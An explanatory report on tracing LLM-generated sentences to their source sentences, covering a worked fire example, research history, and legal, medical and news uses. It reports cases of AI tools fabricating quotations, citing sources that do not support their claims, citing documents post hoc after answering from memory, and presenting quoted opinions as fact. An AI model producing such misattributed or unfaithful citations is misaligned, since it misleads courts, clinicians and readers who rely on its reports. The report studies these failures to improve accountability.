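# Tracing generated text back to its source sentences in long and multi-document inputs

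## What it means to trace a sentence to its sources

Text provenance is the link from each sentence of a text to the input sentences it came from, together with how it was made from them. In this report, a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives, generates the sentences. People give such models long contracts, patient notes or a week of news articles and ask for a summary, a report or an answer. The output is usually fluent, and it reads much the same whether a sentence repeats the input, condenses ten pages of it, draws a conclusion from it or has no basis in it. To tell which of these happened, a reader needs to see the source sentences.

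A model takes in documents through its context window, the text it can process at one time, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When the documents do not fit, or when nobody knows in advance which of them matter, a system can first search for the passages most relevant to a query, a step called retrieval. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the system places those passages in the context window and the model writes from them. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, points out that standard RAG does not by itself link the output to the retrieved documents, so a designer has to add that link. The designer also has to add it when a user pastes the documents straight into the prompt.

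### A report on a fire

Suppose a model receives three short documents about a fire and writes a report of three sentences.

| Label | Where it stands | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Fire log | The alarm came at 02:14. |
| A2 | Fire log | The fire was under control at 05:44. |
| B1 | Hospital statement | Seven people were brought in with smoke inhalation. |
| B2 | Hospital statement | Two of them went home on Monday. |
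| C1 | News article | Seven people were taken to hospital, the hospital said. |
| C2 | News article | A resident, Ana Ruiz, said the exits were locked. |
| t1 | Report | It took three and a half hours to control the fire. |
| t2 | Report | Seven people went to hospital and five were still there on Monday night. |
| t3 | Report | The exits were locked. |

The task has a formal statement in Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TROVE*. One input is a target text $T = \{t_1, \dots, t_n\}$, where each $t_j$ is a target sentence. The other is a collection of documents $D = \{d_1, \dots, d_m\}$, where each document $d_i$ consists of numbered source sentences $s_{i,1}, \dots, s_{i,k_i}$. For every target sentence the system has to return the source sentences behind it, in any number and from any of the documents, and to classify how the target sentence relates to them. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026),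 in *GenProve*, write the result for target sentence $t_j$ as a set of triples:

$$P_j = \{(\text{document}, \text{sentence}, \text{relation}), \dots\}$$

This set is the trace of $t_j$. The relation is a label, and Zhu and colleagues use four: quotation (the target sentence copies all or part of the source sentence), compression (it paraphrases or summarizes), inference (it follows logically from one or more source sentences) and other, which includes cases such as contradiction and negation. Wei and colleagues drop "other". The boundaries between the remaining labels can be disputed. One target sentence may have different labels for different sources.

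### Tracing the report by hand

No source sentence contains the figure in t1. The alarm came at 02:14 (A1), the fire was under control at 05:44 (A2), and the difference is three hours and thirty minutes. The trace is therefore {(A, 1, inference), (A, 2, inference)}. Neither sentence supports the duration on its own, so a program that returns only the most similar source sentence cannot trace t1 correctly, however well it measures similarity. The subtraction also assumes that both times belong to the same night and that the duration is measured from the alarm, not from the first crew's arrival.

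*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) proposed a test of support that later frameworks build on. Source passages P support a sentence s if an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to P, s". Before the test, s has to make sense on its own, so "he was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". The test allows arithmetic, so passages giving Harrison's date of birth and the month of the album's release support the age, even if neither mentions it. In a harder example, the source gives the running times of the three "Lord of the Rings" films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the candidate sentence gives 558 minutes for the whole trilogy. The sum is correct, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical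 edition, which the source specifies only for the first. The paper lists this as a case on which judges may differ. It instructed annotators to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond the text.

The second sentence of the report, t2, contains two claims, where a claim is a minimal statement that a reader can check on its own. One is "Seven people went to hospital." B1 and C1 are equivalent evidence for this claim, meaning that each establishes it alone. The wording of t2 doesn't show which one the model used. Someone choosing a single citation would probably prefer B1, since C1 attributes the number to the hospital.

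"Five were still there on Monday night" depends on both B1 and B2. Seven people came in and two went home, which leaves five. C1 is a poor substitute for B1 here because "them" in B2 refers to the patients in B1. The sum works only if nobody died or moved to another hospital, and no document rules out either. The hospital may also have issued its statement on Monday afternoon, and more patients may have gone home before night. B1 and B2 are therefore the right sentences to list, but on a strict reading they do not fully support "five". A complete trace of t2 would be {(B, 1, compression), (C, 1, compression), (B, 2, inference)}, with B1 also used in the inference. The triples attach to the whole sentence and don't record which claim each source supports, so a reader has to work out which half of t2 goes with which source.

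Sentence t3 is correctly traced to C2 but is still unsupported. It looks the easiest to trace because its four words appear at the end of C2, and its label is quotation. But C2 reports a remark by Ana Ruiz, while t3 states it as fact without attributing it to her. A careful reader would not affirm "According to the news article, the exits were locked," because the article only passes on a resident's account. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to count output that lacks important context as not fully attributable, and that rule covers t3.

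Whether a source supports a sentence therefore depends on the test used. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) sets out three common tests. Exact match requires the words of the output to appear in the source. Valid paraphrase requires the output to restate some of the source's content under the same truth conditions. Textual entailment requires the output to follow from the source. The news article contains the exact words of t3 but does not entail it. The fire log does not contain the exact words of t1, but most readers would say it entails t1.

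Entailment is the test researchers use most, and because human judges are slow and expensive, they often use an entailment model instead, which classifies one passage as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. Given B1, "Seven people went to hospital" follows, "Nobody needed treatment" contradicts it, and "The exits were locked" does neither. This task is also called natural language inference, or NLI.

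To grade a whole trace, an evaluator compares the system's list of sources with a list that people have agreed on. Precision is the share of the cited sources that are right. Recall is the share of the right sources that the system cites. For t1 the right sources are A1 and A2. A system that returns A1 alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2; one that returns A1, A2, B1 and B2 has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is

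$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and comes to 2/3 in both cases, although one system left out half of the evidence and the other padded it with irrelevant sentences. The vocabulary is not quite stable. Worledge and colleagues reserve "recall" for the share of valid sources found for one piece of output, and use "coverage" for the share of pieces that have at least one valid source, which some earlier work had called recall.

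### Support and use

In the definition of provenance, "came from" can mean either that a source supports a sentence or that a model used the source. A source supports a sentence if someone who reads the source can conclude that the sentence is true according to it. A model used a source if that source helped cause the sentence it wrote. Support is a relation between two texts, so anyone who has both can check it. Worledge and colleagues note that the same supporting sources would still apply if another model had produced the same output. Use, however, depends on what happened in the particular model that wrote the sentence.

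A cited document can support a statement even if the model didn't use it to produce that statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model answers Berlin and cites a document in its context that gives Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then cited a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The answer and citation are identical in both cases. They therefore define a citation as faithful if the cited document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

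*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tests the causal condition by removing information. The procedure withholds a piece of information that points to a known answer, keeps everything else fixed, and samples the model's answer four times. The piece counts as influential if the model gave the known answer with the piece present and gives it at most once in the four samples without it. The piece is non-influential if the answer appears in three or four of those samples, or if the model did not give it with the piece present. If the answer appears twice, the case is left unscored. Under this rule, a source that fully supports the answer is still non-influential if the model would have written the same thing without it.

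In the fire report, the source sentences that cause a generated sentence can differ from those that support it. C2 very probably caused t3, since no other source sentence mentions exits, but it does not support t3. B1 and C1 both support "seven people went to hospital", but the model may have used only one of them. If either is withheld, the number is still available in the other. If "seven" survives each removal, neither sentence counts as influential, although the model could hardly have known the number without at least one of them. A definition that removes one source at a time therefore works better for a single source than for duplicated evidence.

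Zhu and colleagues describe their task as finding where a sentence comes from and how it was formed. But they took their target texts from existing datasets, and their annotators could only compare the finished texts with the documents. A person making that comparison can establish support and notice copied wording, but can only infer whether a source was used to write the sentence. That inference is strong for a sentence like t3 and weak for the first half of t2.

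### Neighbouring tasks

Citation writing, in which a system produces text with references in it, is the task most similar to tracing, but its references usually point to larger units of text. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of the studies cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs, and 12% cite sentences. A reference to "news article" after t3 would be accurate, but the reader would still have to find the line about Ana Ruiz to learn that the claim was hers. Ordinary citations also don't label how a sentence relates to its source, so t1 and t3 would end in the same kind of marker, though one is a calculation and the other a copy.

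Fact-checking gathers evidence about a claim and gives a verdict on whether it is true. A trace contains no such verdict. If the hospital miscounted and eight people came in, t2 is false but its trace is unchanged. Rashkin and colleagues likewise leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation. Grounded generation aims to produce text that agrees with its sources. A system that wrote t1 from the fire log would have achieved that even without listing A1 and A2.

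The word "provenance" has two other uses in research on language models. It can refer to authorship, meaning whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and which one. Authorship doesn't affect source tracing, because the report on the fire would have the same supporting sources whoever wrote it. "Provenance" can also refer to training data. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier use "pinpoint provenance" to mean ranking the documents in a candidate corpus by how well they support the knowledge in a model's response. Worledge and colleagues define a training document's contribution causally, by comparison with a model trained without it. Tracing to the input doesn't involve training data and starts from a closed list of sentences, six in the fire example.

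### From text reuse to the 2025 task

Research on tracing goes back at least to the late 1990s. Some of it matched summaries with the documents they summarize, and some looked for reused text in general. *The Decomposition of Human-Written Summary Sentences* (Jing and McKeown, 1999) is an example of the first kind. In *Using Hidden Markov Modeling to Decompose Human-Written Summaries*, Jing (2002) asked three questions about each summary sentence: whether the summarizer built it by reusing text from the document, which of its phrases come from the document, and where in the document those phrases appear. Jing had studied how professionals summarized 30 articles on telecommunications, medicine and law, and found that they almost universally cut and pasted text, then edited it. Six operations covered most of the editing: shortening a sentence, combining sentences, changing the syntax, paraphrasing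 words, making a phrase more general or more specific, and reordering.

Jing's program gave every word in the document an address, made up of its sentence number and its position in the sentence, and looked for the most probable address for each word of the summary. Common words make this hard. In one example, the four words "the communication subcommittee of" occur 44, 1, 2 and 22 times in the document, which allows 44 × 1 × 2 × 22 = 1,936 combinations. The program chose among them with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which each step depends only on the one before. The model gave higher probability to combinations in which neighbouring summary words come from neighbouring places in the document, on the grounds that people cut phrases more often than single words. The method works only when the summary reuses the document's words. Jing treated a sentence as cut and pasted only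 if borrowed phrases made up more than half of its words. Under that rule t1 would count as written from scratch, because it shares only three of its eleven words with the fire log.

*METER* (Clough, Gaizauskas and colleagues, 2002) studied text reuse in journalism, using 944 British newspaper texts and 772 texts from the Press Association, the news agency whose copy the papers subscribed to. Trained journalists judged whether each newspaper story derived wholly, partly or not at all from the agency, and for some of the stories they marked words and phrases as verbatim, rewritten or new. One of the automatic methods aligned each newspaper sentence with up to three agency sentences, which did not have to be consecutive. The best classifier of whole stories reached an average F1 of 0.664 over the three categories. Overlap in single words was a better sign of derivation than overlap in longer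 sequences. Clough and colleagues suggest that this is because independent stories about the same event can share phrases by coincidence, such as quoted speech, and because journalists usually vary the wording when they rewrite agency copy.

For years afterwards, researchers on summarization matched summary sentences with source sentences mainly to produce training data, usually by counting shared words, and did not evaluate the matching itself. *Summary-Source Proposition-level Alignment* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2020) made the matching a task with its own test data, drawn from sets of documents on one topic. It aligned propositions, roughly single facts, because two matching sentences usually contain material that does not match. For example, B1 and t2 match, but the smoke inhalation appears only in B1 and Monday night only in t2. The paper's trained model could also find alignments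 with almost no words in common, where the older methods failed. *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (2024) derived datasets for six separate tasks from such alignments.

Meanwhile, work on text reuse was moving from documents towards sentences. In *Recovering Lexically and Semantically Reused Texts*, MacLaughlin, Xu and Smith (2021) observed that most documents have more than one source, so comparing whole documents cannot recover the connections. Their models predicted which sentences of a target text reuse something from a given source document, but did not identify the source sentence. They wrote that no dataset with such fine annotation existed. Ernst and colleagues had released even finer alignments for summaries the year before, which suggests that the two lines of research had little contact.

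Zhu and colleagues presented their version at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting in Vienna in July 2025. It combined sentence-to-sentence tracing, long or multi-document inputs, and a relation label on each link, and it came with a dataset in English and Chinese. Among the labels, quotation is close to the "verbatim" of Clough and colleagues, and inference includes Jing's generalization and specification. None of the four relations corresponds to the journalists' third label, "new", for information absent from the agency copy. Such a label would have had little use in this dataset, because Zhu and colleagues list the absence of hallucinations (statements that a model makes up) among its limitations.

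## Why naming one document is not enough in legal, medical and news writing

When a language model adds a citation, it usually points to a whole document or a paragraph. For someone who only wants background on a fire, a citation that says only "news article" may be enough. Lawyers, doctors and reporters follow stricter rules, most of which are older than language models. Other people act on what they write or dispute it, so they may have to show where each part of a sentence came from. The invented fire can involve all three professions, since it can lead to a lawsuit, a hospital stay and a news story.

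### Statements of fact in a lawsuit

In a US civil case, a statement about what happened has to rest on the record, meaning the testimony, documents and other materials that the parties have put before the court. When one side asks the judge to decide without a trial, Rule 56(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure normally requires a party asserting a fact to cite "particular parts of materials in the record". The judge need consider only the materials cited. A lawyer who cites a 400-page transcript without a page number has not cited a particular part, even if the proof is somewhere in the transcript.

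Suppose Ana Ruiz sues the owner of the building, and her lawyer has a model draft this sentence: "The exits were locked, and seven people went to hospital with smoke inhalation." The model cites the news article, which mentions the exits and the seven people, so the citation looks right. But only the hospital's statement (B1) mentions smoke inhalation, and the article only repeats what Ruiz told a reporter about the exits (C2). The lawyer needs Ruiz's sworn statement that she tried the doors to support the first half of the sentence, and the hospital's records to support the second. The owner may well accept the number of patients but deny that the exits were locked. With one citation for the whole sentence, the judge can't tell which source supports which half.

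Courts often combine far more material than this. *CaseGen* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 500 Chinese court cases. In one task, a model writes the court's findings of fact from the evidence and the two parties' accounts, which can be incomplete or contradict each other. The average case has 7.92 pieces of evidence of about 700 characters each. Real case files are probably messier. Published judgments usually name the evidence without reproducing it, so legal experts wrote out the contents to match each judgment and left out anything uncertain or possibly false.

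### Statements of law

A statement about what the law is needs an authority, such as a statute or a court decision, and usually an exact page in it, which US lawyers call a pinpoint. The authority also has to apply to the case at hand. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a position paper, lists things to check about a source: whether it supports the claim, and its jurisdiction, date, forum, procedural posture (the stage a case has reached) and status. A decision from one state may not bind a court in another, and a later decision can cancel an earlier one.

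A single citation can mislead even when it points to a relevant case. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples in answers from Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool. One answer, about when police may search a car for the driver's papers without a warrant, presented the rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law. It cited *People v. Lopez*, which concerns the same rule but overturned *Arturo D.* An accurate sentence about the rule would need both the passage in *Arturo D.* that states it and the passage in *Lopez* that ends it. The other answer reported a Missouri law against unauthorized camping on state land and cited the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck that law down. The opinion describes the law, so a program that looks for matching text would accept the citation.

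A court opinion also contains statements that are not the court's own, because judges set out the facts and each side's arguments before they decide. According to Magesh and colleagues, a Westlaw tool wrongly attributed to a court the recognition of players' intellectual property in content they made for the online game Second Life. The tool cited the right opinion, but the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game.

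### Invented cases and real ones that do not fit

The best-known failures in legal writing involve cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief with citations that ChatGPT had invented. Anyone with access to a legal database can catch this by looking up the case. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, distinguishes such fabrication from misrepresentation, in which the case exists but does not support the claim. To catch a misrepresentation, someone has to read the case.

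In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* reports that they cited more than 24 fake authorities, as well as sources that lacked the quoted words or did not support the point. In *United States v. Farris*, decided on April 3, 2026, the authorities at issue were all genuine. Farris's lawyer had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, which drafted the brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges found three quotations that were not in the cited sources. They could not find similar wording in any relevant authority either, which ruled out a simple mix-up of references.

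The brief also misstated what two earlier cases had decided. It said the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did cancel an increase, but it did so because of how the trial court had counted participants, and the defendant had conceded being a supervisor. A reader who checked only that the cited documents existed would not have caught these errors. The judges wrote that citing real authorities did not absolve the lawyer. They refused payment for the appeal, removed the lawyer from the case and referred the matter for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

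A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had seen the same problem in everyday research with the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis. If asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense, the tools might give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a real case, but misstate what the case says.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of court matters in which AI hallucinations played a part. The tracker had reached 2,203 entries, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count shows that the problem persists, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is, because more lawyers now use AI and courts are watching for hallucinations. Regulators have started to put the duty to check citations in writing. The State Bar of California has proposed that lawyers verify both that a cited authority exists and that the citation is accurate. A Texas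 proposal would require anyone who signs a filing to represent that its citations, quotations and holdings (what the cases decided) are not fabricated, which goes further than checking that the cases exist.

### Tests of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues ran the first preregistered test of commercial AI tools for legal research, registering their questions before they collected any answers. They wrote 202 queries: 80 on general legal research, 70 on a particular jurisdiction or time, 22 built on a mistaken premise, and 30 on simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. Between March and May 2024, they tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three tools retrieve documents before they answer. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-4 without retrieval.

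Magesh and colleagues scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong, or if it was right but "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that did not support it. This is stricter than the usual test in computer science. If a tool retrieves a case from the wrong jurisdiction and reports it faithfully, the answer agrees with its source but still counts as misgrounded.

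Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly sourced answers to 65% of the queries, Westlaw's tool to about 42% and Ask Practical Law AI to 19%. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one query in six, and Westlaw's tool on a third. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI left 62% of its answers incomplete, partly because it searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more chances to contain an error. A second scorer independently rated 48 answers and agreed with the first on 85.4% of them. The headline rates combine wrong answers with wrong citations, so they don't show how often a correct sentence cited a source that didn't support it.

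These numbers are now out of date. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a lawyer's commentary, notes that the newer products, LexisNexis's Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025), came out after the test. Both vendors disputed the findings, and Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate. *Farris* shows that the newer CoCounsel can still produce false quotations from real sources, but a single brief isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

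Newer evidence is limited and hard to combine. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each evaluation measures a different task. In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about US law. All four scored higher than a baseline of human lawyers, but *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* reports that the tools struggled with questions about several jurisdictions and about specific citations. One approximate source is least useful for such questions. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

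A survey of state laws is an extreme case of a text with many sources. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the US states, such as whether a state may recover overpaid food benefits from a person's unemployment payments. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Alaska has no such statute on food benefits, but Westlaw's tool answered "yes" and pointed to unrelated sections. STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had built, scored 83%. The comparison was somewhat uneven because Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters of question and context, while Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000.

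The answer key came from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor and had gaps. It listed ten states that let unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business, or that have a law permitting this. STARA found nine of the ten and five more: Maryland, Vermont, California, Washington and Minnesota. Someone who cited the survey for the sentence "ten states have such laws or programs" would have reported the survey accurately but misstated the law. The sentence depends on a provision from each listed state and on a search that found nothing in the others. No source sentence can prove the second part. After the researchers corrected the key, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%, but they checked only STARA's apparent errors against the statutes, so the commercial tools' scores still rest on the uncorrected key.

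Verma tested whether current models can catch misrepresentation when given the source text. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs, treated them as correct, and then altered them by replacing the cited case with an unrelated one, replacing it with another case cited nearby, or changing only the page number. The model received the citing paragraph and the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation gave no page, and had to judge whether the citation supported the claim.

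The 14 model configurations caught 93–100% of citations to unrelated cases. When a citation named the right case but the wrong page, they caught 37–61% of the errors in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. Retrieval can't explain the misses, because the models were given the text of the wrong page. Verma found that models accepted pages that discussed the right topic without supporting the claim.

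A tool for checking citations also has to avoid flagging correct ones. On court opinions, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught about 60% of the wrong page citations and flagged 13% of the correct ones. In an opinion with 50 page citations, 5 of them wrong, it would on average catch 3 of the errors and raise 6 false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged just 4% of the correct citations but caught only 37% of the wrong ones. Asking models to verify support at the cited page increased both the share of errors caught and the share of correct citations flagged.

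The spoiled citations are artificial, and a neighbouring page sometimes does support the claim. Three legal analysts labelled 23 citations from each collection without seeing the expected answers, and their labels matched those answers 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some of the models' apparent misses may therefore be errors in the test. But the drop in detection from wrong cases to wrong pages is far too large for such errors to explain, and a citation to the whole document would hide a wrong page.

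### Hospital records

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary that tells the next doctor what happened and what treatment to continue. The summary condenses notes that many people wrote over days or weeks. To vouch for a sentence in the summary, the doctor writing it has to know who recorded each fact, when, and whether it was still true when the patient left.

Suppose one of the seven people from the fire takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and has these notes:

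| Written | By | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday | Emergency doctor | Smoke inhalation. Takes warfarin 5 mg daily. |
| Sunday | Ward doctor | Blood clotting too slowly. Warfarin cut to 3 mg. |
| Monday | Second ward doctor | Breathing normal, can go home. Takes warfarin 5 mg daily. |

A model might write, "The patient was breathing normally on Monday and went home on warfarin 5 mg," and cite Monday's note, which is the most recent and contains both statements. But the doctor who wrote that note had copied the medication line from Saturday's note, a common shortcut in electronic records, and missed that the dose was cut to 3 mg on Sunday. The correct summary, "Warfarin cut from 5 to 3 mg on Sunday; breathing normal on Monday," draws on all three notes. Choosing the dose that appears in the most notes would also fail, because two give 5 mg and only one gives 3 mg. The patient could go home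 on a dose that a doctor had already judged too high.

Naming a note as the source doesn't establish whether the patient took the drug it mentions. *EHRSummarizer* (Kazemzadeh, Minaifar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for summarizing health records that separates medication a doctor ordered, a pharmacy dispensed, a nurse administered or a patient reported taking. An order alone does not prove that the patient takes the drug. The system also keeps the date of each item and distinguishes an empty allergy list from one that failed to load. Without that distinction, a model could write "no allergies" when the list had never been checked. The proposal comes from companies and reports no test results, but its categories show which details are missing when a citation gives only the name of a note.

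A hospital stay can produce too many notes to check by hand. In *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation*, Landes, Rao and colleagues (2026) found one stay with 1,233 notes in MIMIC-III, a public collection of US intensive-care records. Their second collection, from the University of Illinois hospital, averages about 55 notes per admission (607,872 notes for 11,001 admissions). Their system builds a summary by copying sentences from the notes, so every summary sentence has an exact source.

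This makes each sentence easy to check, but the system can't write a sentence that combines several notes, like the correct one about warfarin. The program that prepares its training data also allows only one source sentence for each sentence of a doctor's summary. It turns sentences into graphs of their meaning and pairs those with the strongest connection. One published example pairs "Coronary artery disease, status post coronary artery bypass grafting" in the summary with "Pre-cardiac catheterization assessment" in a note. Both concern the heart, but the note sentence mentions neither the disease nor the bypass operation, so it can't support the summary sentence. Landes and colleagues asked physicians to judge the finished summaries but did not check these pairs by hand.

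The profession of a note's author matters too. *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays* (Karacan, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) covers intensive care for newborns, where physicians write so much that their notes can overshadow what nurses and therapists record. A summary credited to "the physician's note" could lose a therapist's finding about how a baby feeds. The researchers trained models to sort sentences into categories such as feeding, breathing or physical therapy. They also call this provenance, though it is coarser than finding the source sentence. Their best model reached a weighted F1 (an average that gives common categories more weight) of 0.94 on adult notes like those it had trained on, and 0.60 on 227 passages from three newborn summaries. On this small newborn test, the gain from training was not statistically significant. The researchers explain that such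 tests are slow to make because someone has to compare each summary with every discipline's notes.

*EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a model can answer a medical question and whether it can identify the evidence for the answer. It has 8,036 medical questions, written with the help of a language model, about the discharge summaries of 967 patients with one to five hospital stays each. Each question is followed by a second one that asks for the smallest set of places that fully supports the answer, each given as a note and a section heading. The model chooses from five options. Some wrong options list only part of the evidence, and others add irrelevant sections to the full set, so a model cannot succeed by finding one relevant note or by citing everything.

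All 24 models were better at the medical questions than at the questions about sources, by 22 percentage points on average. The gap was smaller for the strongest models. GPT-5.4 answered 98.3% of the medical questions and 88.4% of the source questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 97.9% and 93.2%. But a doctor asks several questions in a row and needs all the answers to be right. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the best model on this measure, got every answer and every source right for only 52% of patients. Average accuracy was lower for patients with five summaries than for patients with one, by 8.9 points on the medical questions and 5.5 on the source questions.

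The experts who reviewed the questions revised 5.3% of the correct options in the source questions but only 1.3% in the medical ones. This suggests that the model that drafted the questions, like the models tested on them, had more trouble identifying sources than answering medical questions. Only one expert reviewed each patient's questions, and all the records came from one hospital. A section such as "Brief Hospital Course" can describe an entire stay, so a doctor may still have a lot to read even when the model names the correct section.

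### News reporting

A news story has to make clear whose claim it is reporting and why that person would know. In *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing*, Vincent, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish five types of source, which are named people, named organizations, documents, anonymous sources and unnamed groups. They also look for the source's title and for what they call the justification, the words that explain why the source is in the story. In the fire article, Ruiz's justification is that she lives in the building.

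Suppose a reporter asks a model for one sentence on the fire, and it writes, "Seven people went to hospital after a fire in a building with locked exits." If it cites the news article, a reader may think the newspaper established that the exits were locked. A version that names the source of each claim would say that the hospital reported seven people were brought in, and that Ruiz, a resident, said the exits were locked. The reporter can then call the hospital about the number and ask the owner or the fire service about the doors.

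The number seven appears in both the hospital's statement (B1) and the news article (C1), but the article got it from the hospital. A reporter who wrote that "the hospital and press reports" put the number at seven would suggest that two sources had counted the patients. If the hospital miscounted, every report that copied its number is wrong too. The same problem arises when many newspapers rewrite one agency story, as the British papers in Clough and colleagues' collection did. To count independent sources, a system has to know where each document got its information, and this is often missing from the document.

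Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three widely used tools on a reporter's task. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. In July and August 2025, they asked ChatGPT (GPT-5), Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites the documents a user uploads, five questions about the collection. The questions ranged from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for details from particular court cases. They gave each tool 10, 100 or all 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100.

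Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one hallucination. Few involved invented names or numbers. More often, a tool added an interpretation, such as that an article was "written for a general audience" when the article contained nothing about its readers. In one response, ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim absent from the document it cited. The tools also stated opinions as facts, including a senator's view of TikTok's dangers from a hearing and the worries of a person quoted in a news article. Hagar and colleagues call this attribution drift. Sentence t3 of the fire report is a small example.

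NotebookLM hallucinated in 13% of its responses, and ChatGPT and Gemini in 40% of theirs. Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's lower rate to its use of citations, but the evidence for that is weak. The rates come from 2 responses out of 15 and 10 out of 25, and Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a difference at least that large about 15% of the time when there is no real difference. NotebookLM also made the same kinds of mistake as the other two, and one author did all the annotation. The paper's response counts are inconsistent as well. The methods section lists 10 responses from ChatGPT and 15 from Gemini, which fits the limit on uploads, but the results section reverses them. The reported average number of hallucinations per faulty response supports the methods section's counts. With 4 faulty responses from ChatGPT and 6 from Gemini, the averages give a total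 of 36 hallucinations, and the 5 that Hagar and colleagues call "alarming" are 14% of that, which matches the reported figure. With the counts reversed, they would be 16%. Hagar and colleagues treat their numbers as a sign of what goes wrong rather than as precise rates.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), a much larger study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, covers more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged the answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a serious sourcing problem, such as a missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, in 31%. Major accuracy problems were less common, at 20%. The assistants searched the web for their material, so some of these problems may come from the search,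 which isn't needed when a reporter supplies the documents.

Models may be able to help find these problems, though the available test predates much stronger models. Vincent and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 34 news stories containing 557 sourced statements. The models missed some of the statements and had even more trouble finding the justifications.

### What the fields share and where they differ

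All three professions need every source that contributed to a sentence, the exact place in each, the speaker and the date, but they apply these requirements differently:

| Requirement | Law | Medicine | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contributing sources | Evidence for each disputed fact; for a rule, also any decision that changed it | Notes from every day and profession involved | Each independent origin of a claim |
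| Exact place | Page or paragraph | Passage in a particular note | Passage in a document or interview |
| Speaker | Court, party or witness | Author and profession | Person or organization, and how they know |
| Date | Whether the law is in force for this case | When someone observed or ordered something | When the speaker made the statement |

Repetition has a different value in each field. If a higher court repeats a lower court's rule, the rule gains authority, and a lawyer would rather cite the higher court. A second news report that repeats the hospital's number adds no confirmation. In a patient's record, a copied line can do harm by making an old fact look current. A program that removes duplicates would have to treat these cases differently. So would a program that prefers the newest source, because the latest binding decision usually controls the law, but the latest note on the warfarin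 patient was wrong.

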